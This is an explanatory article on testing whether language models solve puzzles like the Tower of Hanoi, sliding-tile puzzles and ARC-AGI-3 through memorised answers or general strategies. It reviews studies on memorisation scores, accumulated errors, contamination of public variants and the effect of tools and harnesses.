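A low score is ambiguous because a model scores zero whether it solves every puzzle both before and after the change or solves none at all. The score is therefore useful only alongside the model's accuracy.

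Ordinary mistakes can also contribute to a high score. If a model has no stored answers and solves each puzzle of this difficulty with probability *p*, independently each time, it will solve the original and then fail the altered version with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so a score of 0.25 could arise without memorisation but a score of 0.36 could not, provided the altered puzzles are no harder. Xie and colleagues used a program to change the puzzles and recompute the answers while keeping the difficulty similar. They also calculated the score on puzzles that the model had never trained on, which gives a baseline for ordinary inconsistency.

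The researchers trained two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people, from two to eight. Scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Changing what a character claimed hurt performance more than changing names or the order of the statements. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers. As with the deceptive names in Mystery Blocksworld, the models seem to have relied on the words' usual meanings. That failure doesn't by itself show that the models had memorised particular puzzles.

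### Memorising and learning together

Xie and colleagues found that a model with a high memorisation score can still have learned to reason. As training continued, the score on the training puzzles rose, while the share of solved puzzles that the model failed after a change fell. The score could rise because accuracy was rising too. With invented figures, if accuracy goes from 0.50 to 0.95 and the failure share drops from 0.60 to 0.45, the score rises from 0.30 to about 0.43, but the model solves both versions of 52% of the puzzles, up from 20%.

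The models also improved on puzzles they hadn't seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. A random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles even when every training answer was wrong about at least one character. Memorising those answers would only have taught it mistakes, so it must have learned something more general from the correct parts.

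A model might recite the seven-move solution when it recognises the standard three-disk Tower of Hanoi, but use goal recursion when the disks start in a scrambled position. Showing that it recites therefore doesn't settle whether it has a strategy. The tester has to check how well it does on the altered puzzles, and success there is evidence of a strategy even if the model does much better on familiar ones.

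### Variants that become familiar

Altered puzzles become less useful as tests once they are public, because developers may collect them and their answers from the web, and a later model could pass by recalling them. The 149 variants in *PHANTOM RECALL* have been available since October 2025, so a high score from a model trained after that date would be hard to interpret. Deceptive versions of Mystery Blocksworld have been public even longer, since 2023.

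The best control is to generate new variants after the model has finished training. This is easy for puzzles that a program can write and solve. Xie and colleagues estimate that their generator can produce about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles, roughly 30% of which have a single solution. A tester can also draw new random names for each run of Mystery Blocksworld, or choose a new start and goal for the Tower of Hanoi. Handwritten riddles take more work, because someone has to write new ones and keep them private until the test is over. An old variant can still be useful when a model fails it, since any exposure to the published answer should have made the variant easier.

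## Testing by making the puzzle longer

The easiest way to make a new instance is to make the puzzle larger. Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi doesn't change the rules or the goal, and the recursive method still works, but a move list stored for the smaller tower no longer does. With eight disks, the seven-disk list is wrong from its first move because it sends disk 1 to peg C instead of peg B. A model with a general method should therefore keep succeeding as the tower grows, while a model with a few stored lists should fail at the first size it hasn't stored.

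A longer list also gives the solver more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a list of *m* moves with probability *p*ᵐ. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles *m*, which lowers the chance of success to roughly its square.

| Disks | Moves | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 | *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
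| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right solves the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks and less than 2% of the time with twelve, although its method never changes. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, the drop looks like a sudden loss of ability.

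A model can therefore get nearly every token right and still get the full list of moves wrong. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small Mamba models on puzzles with up to eight disks. On twelve disks, the models got at least 99.75% of tokens right, but how often they got the whole solution right depended on the random seed used in training. If 0.25% of tokens were wrong and the errors were independent, hardly any list of 4,095 moves would be fully correct.

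### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues made this kind of test famous with *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 and revised that November. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, 25 attempts at each size of four puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps *n* red checkers with *n* blue ones along a row with one gap, by sliding or jumping them forwards. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World is a version of the block-stacking puzzle.

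| Puzzle | Length of shortest solution | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | four checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 crossings for three pairs | mostly from three pairs |
| Blocks World | grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% with four blocks and almost none with thirty |

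On small puzzles, models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size where they began to fail, they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The Decoder reports that a Spanish team repeated and extended the study and found the same steep decline.

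Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got about 100 moves into the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but it went wrong by about move 4 of an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues think this is probably because larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so few were in the models' training data.

They didn't search any training data, so the familiarity explanation is a guess, and there is a reason to doubt it. The three-pair puzzle has the same rules as the centuries-old riddle of the three jealous husbands, whose 11-crossing solution is easy to find. If familiarity explained the models' success, they should have done well on this puzzle too, unless the change to actors and agents hid the resemblance. Another explanation is that River Crossing is harder to solve one step at a time. A Hanoi solver can find every move with the cyclic rule, without looking ahead, whereas a River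 Crossing solver has to avoid crossings that lead to a dead end.

### Objections to the test

Critics first objected that the longer solutions exceeded the models' output limit. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 8 tokens, so the 13-disk solution wouldn't fit within the models' 64,000-token limit. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, used 10 tokens per move and put the limit at 12 or 13 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,500 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper.

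Lawsen also suggests that models stop early even when they could continue. In one rerun of the test, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain unfinished lists of moves, and perhaps the shorter chains of thought. It doesn't explain wrong moves in the middle of a list. With eight disks, which take 255 moves to solve, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

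The objection about River Crossing was correct. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, but replied that most models fail starting at three pairs anyway, where a solution exists.

A long list of moves could also go wrong by chance, because the software that picks each token sometimes picks an unlikely one. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token. When Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 this way, it collapsed at eight disks. With normal sampling, it solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine.

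Unlucky draws are therefore not the main cause. But the most probable token can still be wrong, so these runs don't rule out slips. Also, 25 attempts provide little more evidence than one, because a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time and there is only one standard Hanoi puzzle of each size.

People make mistakes on long puzzles too. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that takes Apple's side, acknowledges that many people fail with eight disks, but argues that we invented computers to do such tedious work without mistakes. That is a fair demand of a useful machine, but it doesn't help decide whether a model understands the strategy, since we wouldn't conclude that a person doesn't understand it because they made a mistake at move 100.

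### Knowing a method and carrying it out

A solver can know a method and still carry it out badly. To test knowledge of the method separately, Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote correct recursive programs with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so allowing them would not show whether a model can follow the steps. They compare the critics to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. Their reply seems right on this point, because the program is the same for 15 disks as for three, so asking for it does not test how a model handles longer puzzles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could give a method that works for any number of disks and could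 not reliably carry it out for eight, so its failure to list the moves is poor evidence that it had never learned a general method.

The opposite experiment gives the model the method to see whether it does better. Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the recursive method to the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The pseudocode should have helped if the models had failed because they didn't know the method. Critics said that it couldn't help, because the models already knew this method. The researchers then tried Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no real gain.

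However, the Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still has to find the solution itself. The recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi does determine every move, but it is awkward to follow on paper because the solver has to keep track of an unfinished task for each of the larger disks.

An easier method does seem to help. *Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles* reports that models performed substantially better when given simple algorithms, and that the collapse came at larger puzzle sizes. It also proves that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can express some of these algorithms more easily than general-purpose search. The cyclic rule is simple in this sense, since it needs only the previous move and the current position. So Apple's result may apply more to recursive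 instructions than to instructions in general.

If a computer does all the execution, the puzzle tests only the model's choice of method. Khan and colleagues let two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, write and run Python programs for River Crossing puzzles. Both wrote correct search programs for puzzles with up to five pairs. Without the tool, o4-mini had sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". On a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, both models started with a flawed plan. o4-mini simulated its plan, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o ran its plan and submitted the wrong answer. The models differed in whether they checked and replaced a bad strategy. These are single cases, but they show that perfect execution doesn't make every model succeed.

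### When software keeps track of the board

Carrying out a Hanoi solution involves remembering where the disks are. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) used software to keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time by calling a tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models could also see all their previous moves.

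The models collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list at once. If losing track of the disks had caused the collapse, this change should have delayed it. The models often got stuck in loops. With eight disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a continuation they had already tried.

The loops are better evidence about strategy than the failures. Every move in a loop is legal, so the model isn't making the kind of mistake that comes from misremembering the board. But a model that loops can't be consistently applying either the cyclic rule or goal recursion. The cyclic rule never repeats a position while solving a full tower. Goal recursion can start from any position, so a solver that used it consistently would recover from a slip and reach the goal.

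Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. With more disks, the choices differed more from both, which suggests that the models were following fixed habits rather than guessing. The researchers think that writing the whole list at once may have been easier because the models could use memorised solutions.

Another possible explanation is that the growing record of earlier moves distracted the models. The study can't settle this because it reports only single runs of two models, and the researchers didn't try other temperatures or take a vote among several answers. The results do make it less likely that poor memory for the board was the whole problem.

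### A formula for slips

In *A model of errors in transformers*, the physicist Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind argue that models fail on long lists because small errors build up. When a model computes a token, a mechanism called attention weights the earlier tokens so that the model draws mostly on the relevant ones. In a long list of similar moves, attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones.

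They turn this into a formula in three steps:

1. The model's internal result differs from the ideal one by an error with *q* independent parts, each following a bell curve.
2. The typical size of each part grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*.
3. The model prints a wrong token if the total error passes a fixed threshold at any point in the list.

The probability of a perfect list is then

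accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) ÷ Γ(*q*/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. This is the probability that the squares of *q* random numbers from a standard bell curve add up to less than *q*/(*rc*²).

The parameter *r* is a noise rate that sets how quickly errors build up. *q* is the number of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong, which is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

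Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they always used ten disks and asked for only the first *c* moves, so they could ask for more moves without adding disks. They shuffled the disk labels as a partial guard against memorised solutions. For example, the smallest disk might be labelled 0 and the next smallest 7. They also gave the models the binary rule, which uses the move number to determine which disk to move.

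Accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew, and the formula fitted the results well. The fitted value of *q* was between 3.0 and 3.4 for all three models, but *r* varied widely. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy of about 60% at 34 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The next table shows the accuracy that the fitted formula gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, the last column shows what the accuracy would be if every move had the same chance of error, set so that the two accuracies are equal at 100 moves.

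| Moves requested | Fitted formula | Constant chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |
| 300 | 7% | 40% |

The formula gives almost perfect accuracy on short lists, then a rapid fall as the lists get longer, because a small error doesn't affect the answer until it crosses the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant chance of error didn't fit their data well. The formula also explains why setting the temperature to zero wouldn't help, since the error arises before the software chooses a token.

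The good fit doesn't confirm every step of the theory, because a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted the data about as well. The researchers preferred their own version mainly because its values of *q* were easier to interpret.

The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added ordinary numbers. The researchers suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to follow one method, its results fitted the curve again. The smoothness of the curve may therefore indicate whether a model uses the same method at every length.

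Changing the layout of the work can also reduce errors. For multiplication, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place value by rewriting the numbers as polynomials. It then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. We would expect this if the model had been losing track of digit positions, but the new prompt also changed the method and included an instruction to check carefully.

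### Why the curve can't settle the question

Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi comes from accumulated errors and not from a failure of reasoning. Their runs show that errors in applying a method can produce a collapse on their own, because the models were given the method and only had to apply it. But in Apple's study the models usually had to supply the method themselves, so the runs don't show that such errors caused the collapse there.

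A solver with no general method can produce the same curve. Suppose one solver knows the recursive method but gets each move wrong 0.25% of the time. Another pieces the solution together from memorised copies of the three-disk pattern, and 98% of the time it gets both the copy and the larger disk's next move right. The ten-disk solution takes 1,023 moves, which include 128 copies of the pattern, so if errors are independent, each solver completes it correctly about 8% of the time.

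| Disks | Knows the method, slips on 0.25% of moves | Pieces together patterns, 98% right each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 92% |
| 7 | 73% | 72% |
| 8 | 53% | 52% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% |

The success rates of these two solvers are too close to distinguish with any practical number of trials. An error curve shows how mistakes add up over many steps, but not why the model usually gets a step right.

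The accuracy curve therefore can't settle the argument over Apple's study. A model's accuracy could collapse on longer puzzles because it lacks the strategy or because slips accumulate, and a curve that fits the second explanation doesn't rule out the first. To tell them apart, a tester has to remove the slips or look at the errors themselves.

### A million correct moves

In November 2025, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model.

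The system made fresh calls to the model for each move. Each call contained the rules, a three-disk example, the cyclic rule, the previous move and the current position. The model had to return one move and the position that would follow. Software then passed these to the calls for the next move, so no call had to include a long list of earlier moves.

The system also corrected errors by voting at every step. It collected at least three answers and continued until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. They also made it more likely that two calls would fail on the same step, which is the main danger in voting.

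If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³).

With *p* = 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the system has about a 99.9% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. Without the vote, its chance would be practically zero. With *p* = 0.99, its chance would be only about 34% even with the vote, so the system needs a model that is already very reliable on a single move.

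Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution, not of insight. They chose the cyclic rule partly because models suggest it most often when the prompt contains no strategy. That is some evidence that the models can recall a general method, but in this experiment the researchers supplied the method.

The model could also make the correct moves without working out which peg the tower should end on. The prompt tells it to always move the smallest disk in the same order, from the first peg to the second and then to the third, which is right for 20 disks. With 19 disks, the same instructions would build the tower on the middle peg, even though every move would be legal. A million correct moves are therefore excellent evidence that the system could carry out a rule, but no evidence that the model understood why the rule works.

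When the model saw only one position at a time, its error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, so a taller tower doesn't seem to make a single move much harder. The earlier failures in Apple's study must have come from something else, such as the growing length of the text or the need to organise the whole solution.

### Do newer models still collapse?

The models Apple tested are now old, as are most of the others in this debate. In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", but the article gives no measurements to support this. He also said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

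No one seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model that would confirm or refute Bubeck's claim. The closest study is from April 2026, when Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro. They report that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of the position. But GPT-5 Pro is older than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't contradict Bubeck's claim.

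His statement is plausible. Subbarao Kambhampati, who disagrees with him about how these models work, also told Quanta Magazine that newer models appear to have extended the limit, though unevenly. He calls it the "inference horizon" and links it to how far a model has been trained to follow steps.

If GPT-5.5 reliably solves ten or twelve disks, Apple's results no longer describe a limit of reasoning models in general. That still wouldn't show how the model solves them, because it may have been trained on the solutions. Apple's test is famous, and a short program can generate as many long Hanoi solutions as a developer wants. A rerun would be more informative if it also included scrambled starting positions, whose solutions a model is less likely to have seen.

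### What the first error can reveal

Success rates don't distinguish between failures, but an incorrect move list contains more information because different procedures should go wrong in different places and in different ways. The table lists some predictions for a tall tower.

| Procedure | Where the first error is likely | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting the list for a smaller tower | at the first move, or just after the smaller list ends | the smaller tower ends up on the wrong peg, or a correct run suddenly breaks off |
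| Goal recursion | at the start, or just after a large disk has moved, when there are many goals to set | legal moves that build a smaller tower on the wrong peg |
| Cyclic rule | anywhere | the smallest disk goes the wrong way or misses its turn |
| Binary rule | where the solver misreads the move number | the wrong disk moves |
| Any rule, with a faulty record of the board | more often as the list gets longer | a move that would be right if the disks were where the solver thinks they are |

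In the seven-disk puzzle, for example, Qwen3-4B illegally moved disk 5 on move 23. The smallest disk should make every odd-numbered move, so the model was no longer following even the basic alternation that the cyclic rule depends on.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, although it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The twelve-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so a solver that applied the cyclic rule and made random errors should have gone wrong at about the same place in both.

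The model also seems to make more errors per move when there are more disks. It was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means a 97% success rate, it made an error on about 0.1% of moves. With ten disks, a first error around move 100 suggests a rate of about 1%, so random slips at a constant rate don't explain the results. Text that builds up during the attempt might explain part of the increase, but the model may also have used a different procedure for the taller towers, or planned less carefully. Goal recursion is one possible explanation, since a solver has to set more goals before the first move when there are more disks.

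These figures should be read with some caution because Apple's checker looked only for illegal moves and a wrong final position. The smallest disk can always move legally to either of the other pegs, so a model can depart from the shortest solution long before it breaks a rule. The first move that differs from the shortest solution would be a better measure. Averages can also hide a pattern. If half of the first errors came at move 8 and half at move 92, the average would be move 50, even though no first error occurred there.

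A tester can find out what kind of error a model has made by asking for the position after every move as well as the move itself. *LEAD* (2026) uses this format for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the best strategy already in the prompt. If the model chooses the wrong move from the right position, it has misapplied the strategy. A model that chooses the right move but then writes down the wrong position has applied the strategy correctly and made an error in recording the result.

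Even a model that states the rule correctly can make a wrong move because it misreads the board. In the million-move solution, Meyerson and colleagues needed 18 votes to settle step 10,241, more than for any other step. In one wrong answer, the model correctly stated that it had to make the only legal move that left disk 1 alone. It then read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and placed disk 13 on it. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. A checker that recorded only the illegal move would not have revealed the cause of the error.

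## Testing on puzzles the model cannot have seen

A tester can make sure in two ways that a model has not seen a particular puzzle. One is to train the model on data that the tester has chosen and can search. The other is to test a finished model on a puzzle created after its training ended, or on one drawn at random from so many possible puzzles that nobody is likely to have written it down.

Training a large model is expensive, so testers who control the training data usually work with a tiny model trained only on the puzzle. Their results may not apply to a model trained on much of the web. Testers can use new puzzles with any model, even one whose training data is secret, but in that case they can't tell how many similar puzzles it was trained on.

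### A million solved boards

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on the 15 puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle in a four-by-four frame. The model learned no human language. Its 17 tokens were the fifteen tiles, the gap, and a full stop marking the end of a solution. Each training text gave the starting board in 16 tokens, then the tile that moved at each step, then the full stop. Bhatia drew a million random boards and used a program called the teacher to solve them all.

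The model then attempted 3,000 random boards that were not in its training data. It printed exactly the moves that the teacher would have made on 2,996 of them. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on two, for an overall success rate of 99.9%.

The model can't have been looking up whole solutions. A million boards is about a ten-millionth of the 10.5 trillion possible ones, and a full table of best moves would not fit even in a model with a trillion parameters. The match with the teacher is also stronger evidence than a match on the Tower of Hanoi would be, because a scrambled board has many possible solutions and the teacher's are long (one that Bhatia shows has 88 moves). A model that reproduces them move for move must have learned something very close to the teacher's procedure, at least for boards like these.

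Bhatia next gave the model a board one move from completion. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where the correct answer was just the full stop. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

### Why the easiest board was the hardest

The reason is that Bhatia drew the training boards at random, and most random boards need at least 30 moves even with perfect play. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards have about a 28% chance of including at least one such board and about a one-in-ten-million chance of including the solved board. Easy starting boards were therefore *out of distribution*, meaning that they differed from the training examples in a way the tester can name, in this case their distance from the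 goal.

Yet the model had seen nearly finished boards a million times in training. Only two boards are one move from completion, and every solution passes through one of them just before the end. The model made that last move correctly in 2,998 of its 3,000 tests. But its training texts almost certainly never began with either of those boards. After the 16 tokens of a starting board, the texts continued with moves suited to a scrambled board, and training made those moves more and more probable. No example taught the model to respond differently to an easy starting board, which explains how it could be very confident in a wrong answer.

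A solver that chose its moves based on the goal would treat a board the same way wherever it appeared. Bhatia's model didn't, so it had not learned a strategy that covers the whole puzzle, though it had clearly learned more than a list of answers. It had learned a procedure that reproduces the teacher's moves from scrambled boards but fails close to the goal. By contrast, Bhatia points out, people learning the puzzle can finish an easy board long before they can solve a hard one.

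More random testing would not have revealed the fault. Bhatia calculates that someone who drew a new board every second would wait about eight thousand years to see one that the model failed on. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix the fault, but only a tester who had thought of easy boards would know to add them.

Random positions in the Tower of Hanoi have the same bias. With ten disks, only one position in 59,049 is the finished tower, so a tester who draws starting positions at random should add some nearly finished towers by hand. A large language model is unlikely to fail exactly as Bhatia's model did, since its training text includes plenty about what it means to finish a puzzle, but it could have other gaps where it had few training examples.

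### Models trained on Hanoi solutions

Two groups trained models on Tower of Hanoi solutions, then tested them on puzzles with more disks, and got very different results.

The models that Mannem and colleagues trained on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with one to seven disks solved none of the 18 instances with eight, nine or ten disks. For the smaller sizes, the paper's text gives a success rate of at most 1.11% on held-out instances of the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, but its tables give 11.11% for the Tower of Hanoi. The tables must be right, because the best model solved one of nine instances.

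That result is surprising because a model only had to swap the names of the pegs to solve a held-out instance. The dataset has six instances for each number of disks, one for each choice of start and goal peg, so each held-out instance differed from several training instances only in those names. Mannem and colleagues partly blame errors that build up over long solutions, but such errors can't explain failures on small towers. In their worked example, a model that gets 5% of its steps wrong still solves the two-disk puzzle 86% of the time.

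The same type of model solved 97% of held-out Blocks World instances at the training sizes and 81% of those with eight to ten blocks. In both Blocks World and the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can check a move by looking only at the tops of two stacks or pegs. The researchers think this ease of checking partly explains the model's success on Blocks World, but it is not a convincing difference between the puzzles. Blocks World also had 549 instances at the training sizes, compared with 42 for the Tower of Hanoi, and its solutions were much shorter.

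In *To Infinity and Beyond*, researchers at Apple gave their models far more help. The models could use the earlier text as an external memory by moving a pointer along it and reading one token at a time. The training texts also spelled out a method. The solver first used the pointer to check whether the number of disks was odd or even, which determines the first move. It then followed a version of the cyclic rule and wrote the new position after every move. The disks had random sizes from 1 to 100, so two texts with the same number of disks were rarely identical.

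The researchers trained five kinds of network this way, and separately on texts that used the recursive method. The table shows the largest tower each kind solved more than 5% of the time, and how often it solved towers of that size.

| Network | Cyclic-type rule, trained on up to 8 disks | Recursive method, trained on up to 7 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 12 disks (49%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| LSTM | 8 disks (100%) | 9 disks (83%) |
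| GRU | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Pythia | 8 disks (100%) | 7 disks (100%) |
| Mistral-style | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (87%) |

Mamba's 49% success rate on twelve disks is impressive because a solution in this format takes more than 385,000 tokens and counted as correct only if every token was correct. If errors were independent, this rate would mean about one error in every 540,000 tokens. The model could not have copied these solutions from a stored list, since it had never trained on more than eight disks. But 49% was the best result from ten training runs.

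Four of the five networks solved larger towers than they were trained on when using the recursive method, but only Mamba did so with the cyclic-type rule. The researchers' conclusion that the recursive method carried over less well to larger towers is therefore true of Mamba but not of most of the others.

Mamba's success is a clear case of a recalled algorithm. The training texts demonstrated every step of the method, and the network learned to carry it out on towers larger than any it had trained on. Mannem and colleagues' models, which were given only positions and goals, came much closer to having to discover a method themselves. But they had only 33 Hanoi instances to learn from, so their failure is weak evidence that a network can't discover one.

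### Puzzles from a generator

If a company has already trained the model, the tester has to create puzzles that are new to it. *BeyondBench* uses programs to generate new instances of 44 kinds of task. For the Tower of Hanoi, the generator varies the number of disks from 3 to 12, the letters that name the pegs, and the starting position. The paper reports more than 10¹⁸ possible instances. That seems too high, since these settings allow about 5 × 10¹⁵ even if any position can be the goal, and changing the letters doesn't really change the puzzle. Still, a large random instance is very unlikely to match one in the training data by chance.

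This protection depends on the seed, the number that starts the random generator. The researchers used seed 42 for their main results and published the generator, so a later tester needs a new seed.

Most of the open models in the study did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. The study also compared models with and without tools such as code execution. On the hard tasks, which include the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-5 scored 50.3% without tools and 71.7% with them. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, went from 22.3% to 69.8%. With tools, the small model scored nearly as high as the large one, so the higher scores probably come more from writing and running programs than from working through the puzzles.

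Testing on new instances can't exclude the effect of practice on the same type of puzzle, as one experiment shows. The researchers trained five models on 66,000 generated instances and tested them on instances generated from a different seed. Scores rose by 27% to 38% on the easy and medium tasks, and by 10% to 15% on the hard ones. The researchers present the smaller gain as evidence that their test resists contamination. But the models had trained on none of the test instances, so the gains also show how much practice on a type of puzzle helps with new examples of it. The researchers wouldn't object, because they set out to exclude only memorised instances and count learning a general method from similar problems as real learning.

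### Random boards for commercial models

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models without tools on 50 random boards of the 8-puzzle, the three-by-three version of the 15 puzzle. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 solvable boards, and a table with a best move for each would need about 363,000 bits, which even a very small language model could hold. So even if the models had solved the boards, that alone would not have ruled out memorisation.

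The models mostly failed. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the boards on its first attempt when the prompt demonstrated a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one board under one of the three prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Schepanowski and Ling then let the models continue failed attempts from the last valid position, up to three times. When the researchers also described the error and gave the length of the shortest solution, GPT-5-Thinking's total rose to 68%. Its solutions were very indirect, averaging 49 moves on boards that needed only 21.

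In a further experiment, software gave the model the current board, the legal moves and the model's previous move at every turn, and the model had only to choose one move. No model solved any board within 50 moves. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. GPT-5-mini more often kept moving until it reached the limit, and on average its 47 or so legal moves brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their correct places.

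With this help, GPT-5-Thinking's score fell from 30% to zero, which suggests that losing track of the tiles wasn't the main obstacle. Su and colleagues' models also did worse on the Tower of Hanoi when software kept track of the disks. The test was still harsh, because a repeated position ended the run and the model could see only its last move, not the positions it had already visited. But a solver that planned a full route from each board wouldn't need that history, since each move would bring it one step closer to the goal.

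The models in this study date from 2025, and their successors may do much better. The boards were new to the models, but the puzzle is a standard example in artificial intelligence textbooks, so a later model that solved every board could be using a search method from its training data.

### Games that state no rules

A stricter test also makes the type of puzzle new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the actions do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The games use no language and require only basic ideas such as objects and counting. In the foundation's tests, people could solve all of them. When the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder.

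A model cannot have memorised a solution or a textbook method for a game whose rules nobody has published. Success on such a game is therefore stronger evidence that the model derived a strategy than success on the Tower of Hanoi can be, provided that people did not supply the strategy. The Decoder reports a test in which people wrote special software to help Claude Opus 4.6 with one known game. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the successful strategy seems to have come largely from the software's developers.

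The foundation now tests models in two general setups, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness in September 2026. With the Provider Adapter it scored 99.9%, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter by December.

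OpenAI had already noticed the effect of memory with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one setting that keeps the model's reasoning and another that condenses long conversations. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. Its earlier failure at that game was therefore poor evidence that it couldn't work out the rules. It may have worked some of them out and then lost them, just as a solver can know the recursive method and still lose its place in a long Hanoi solution.

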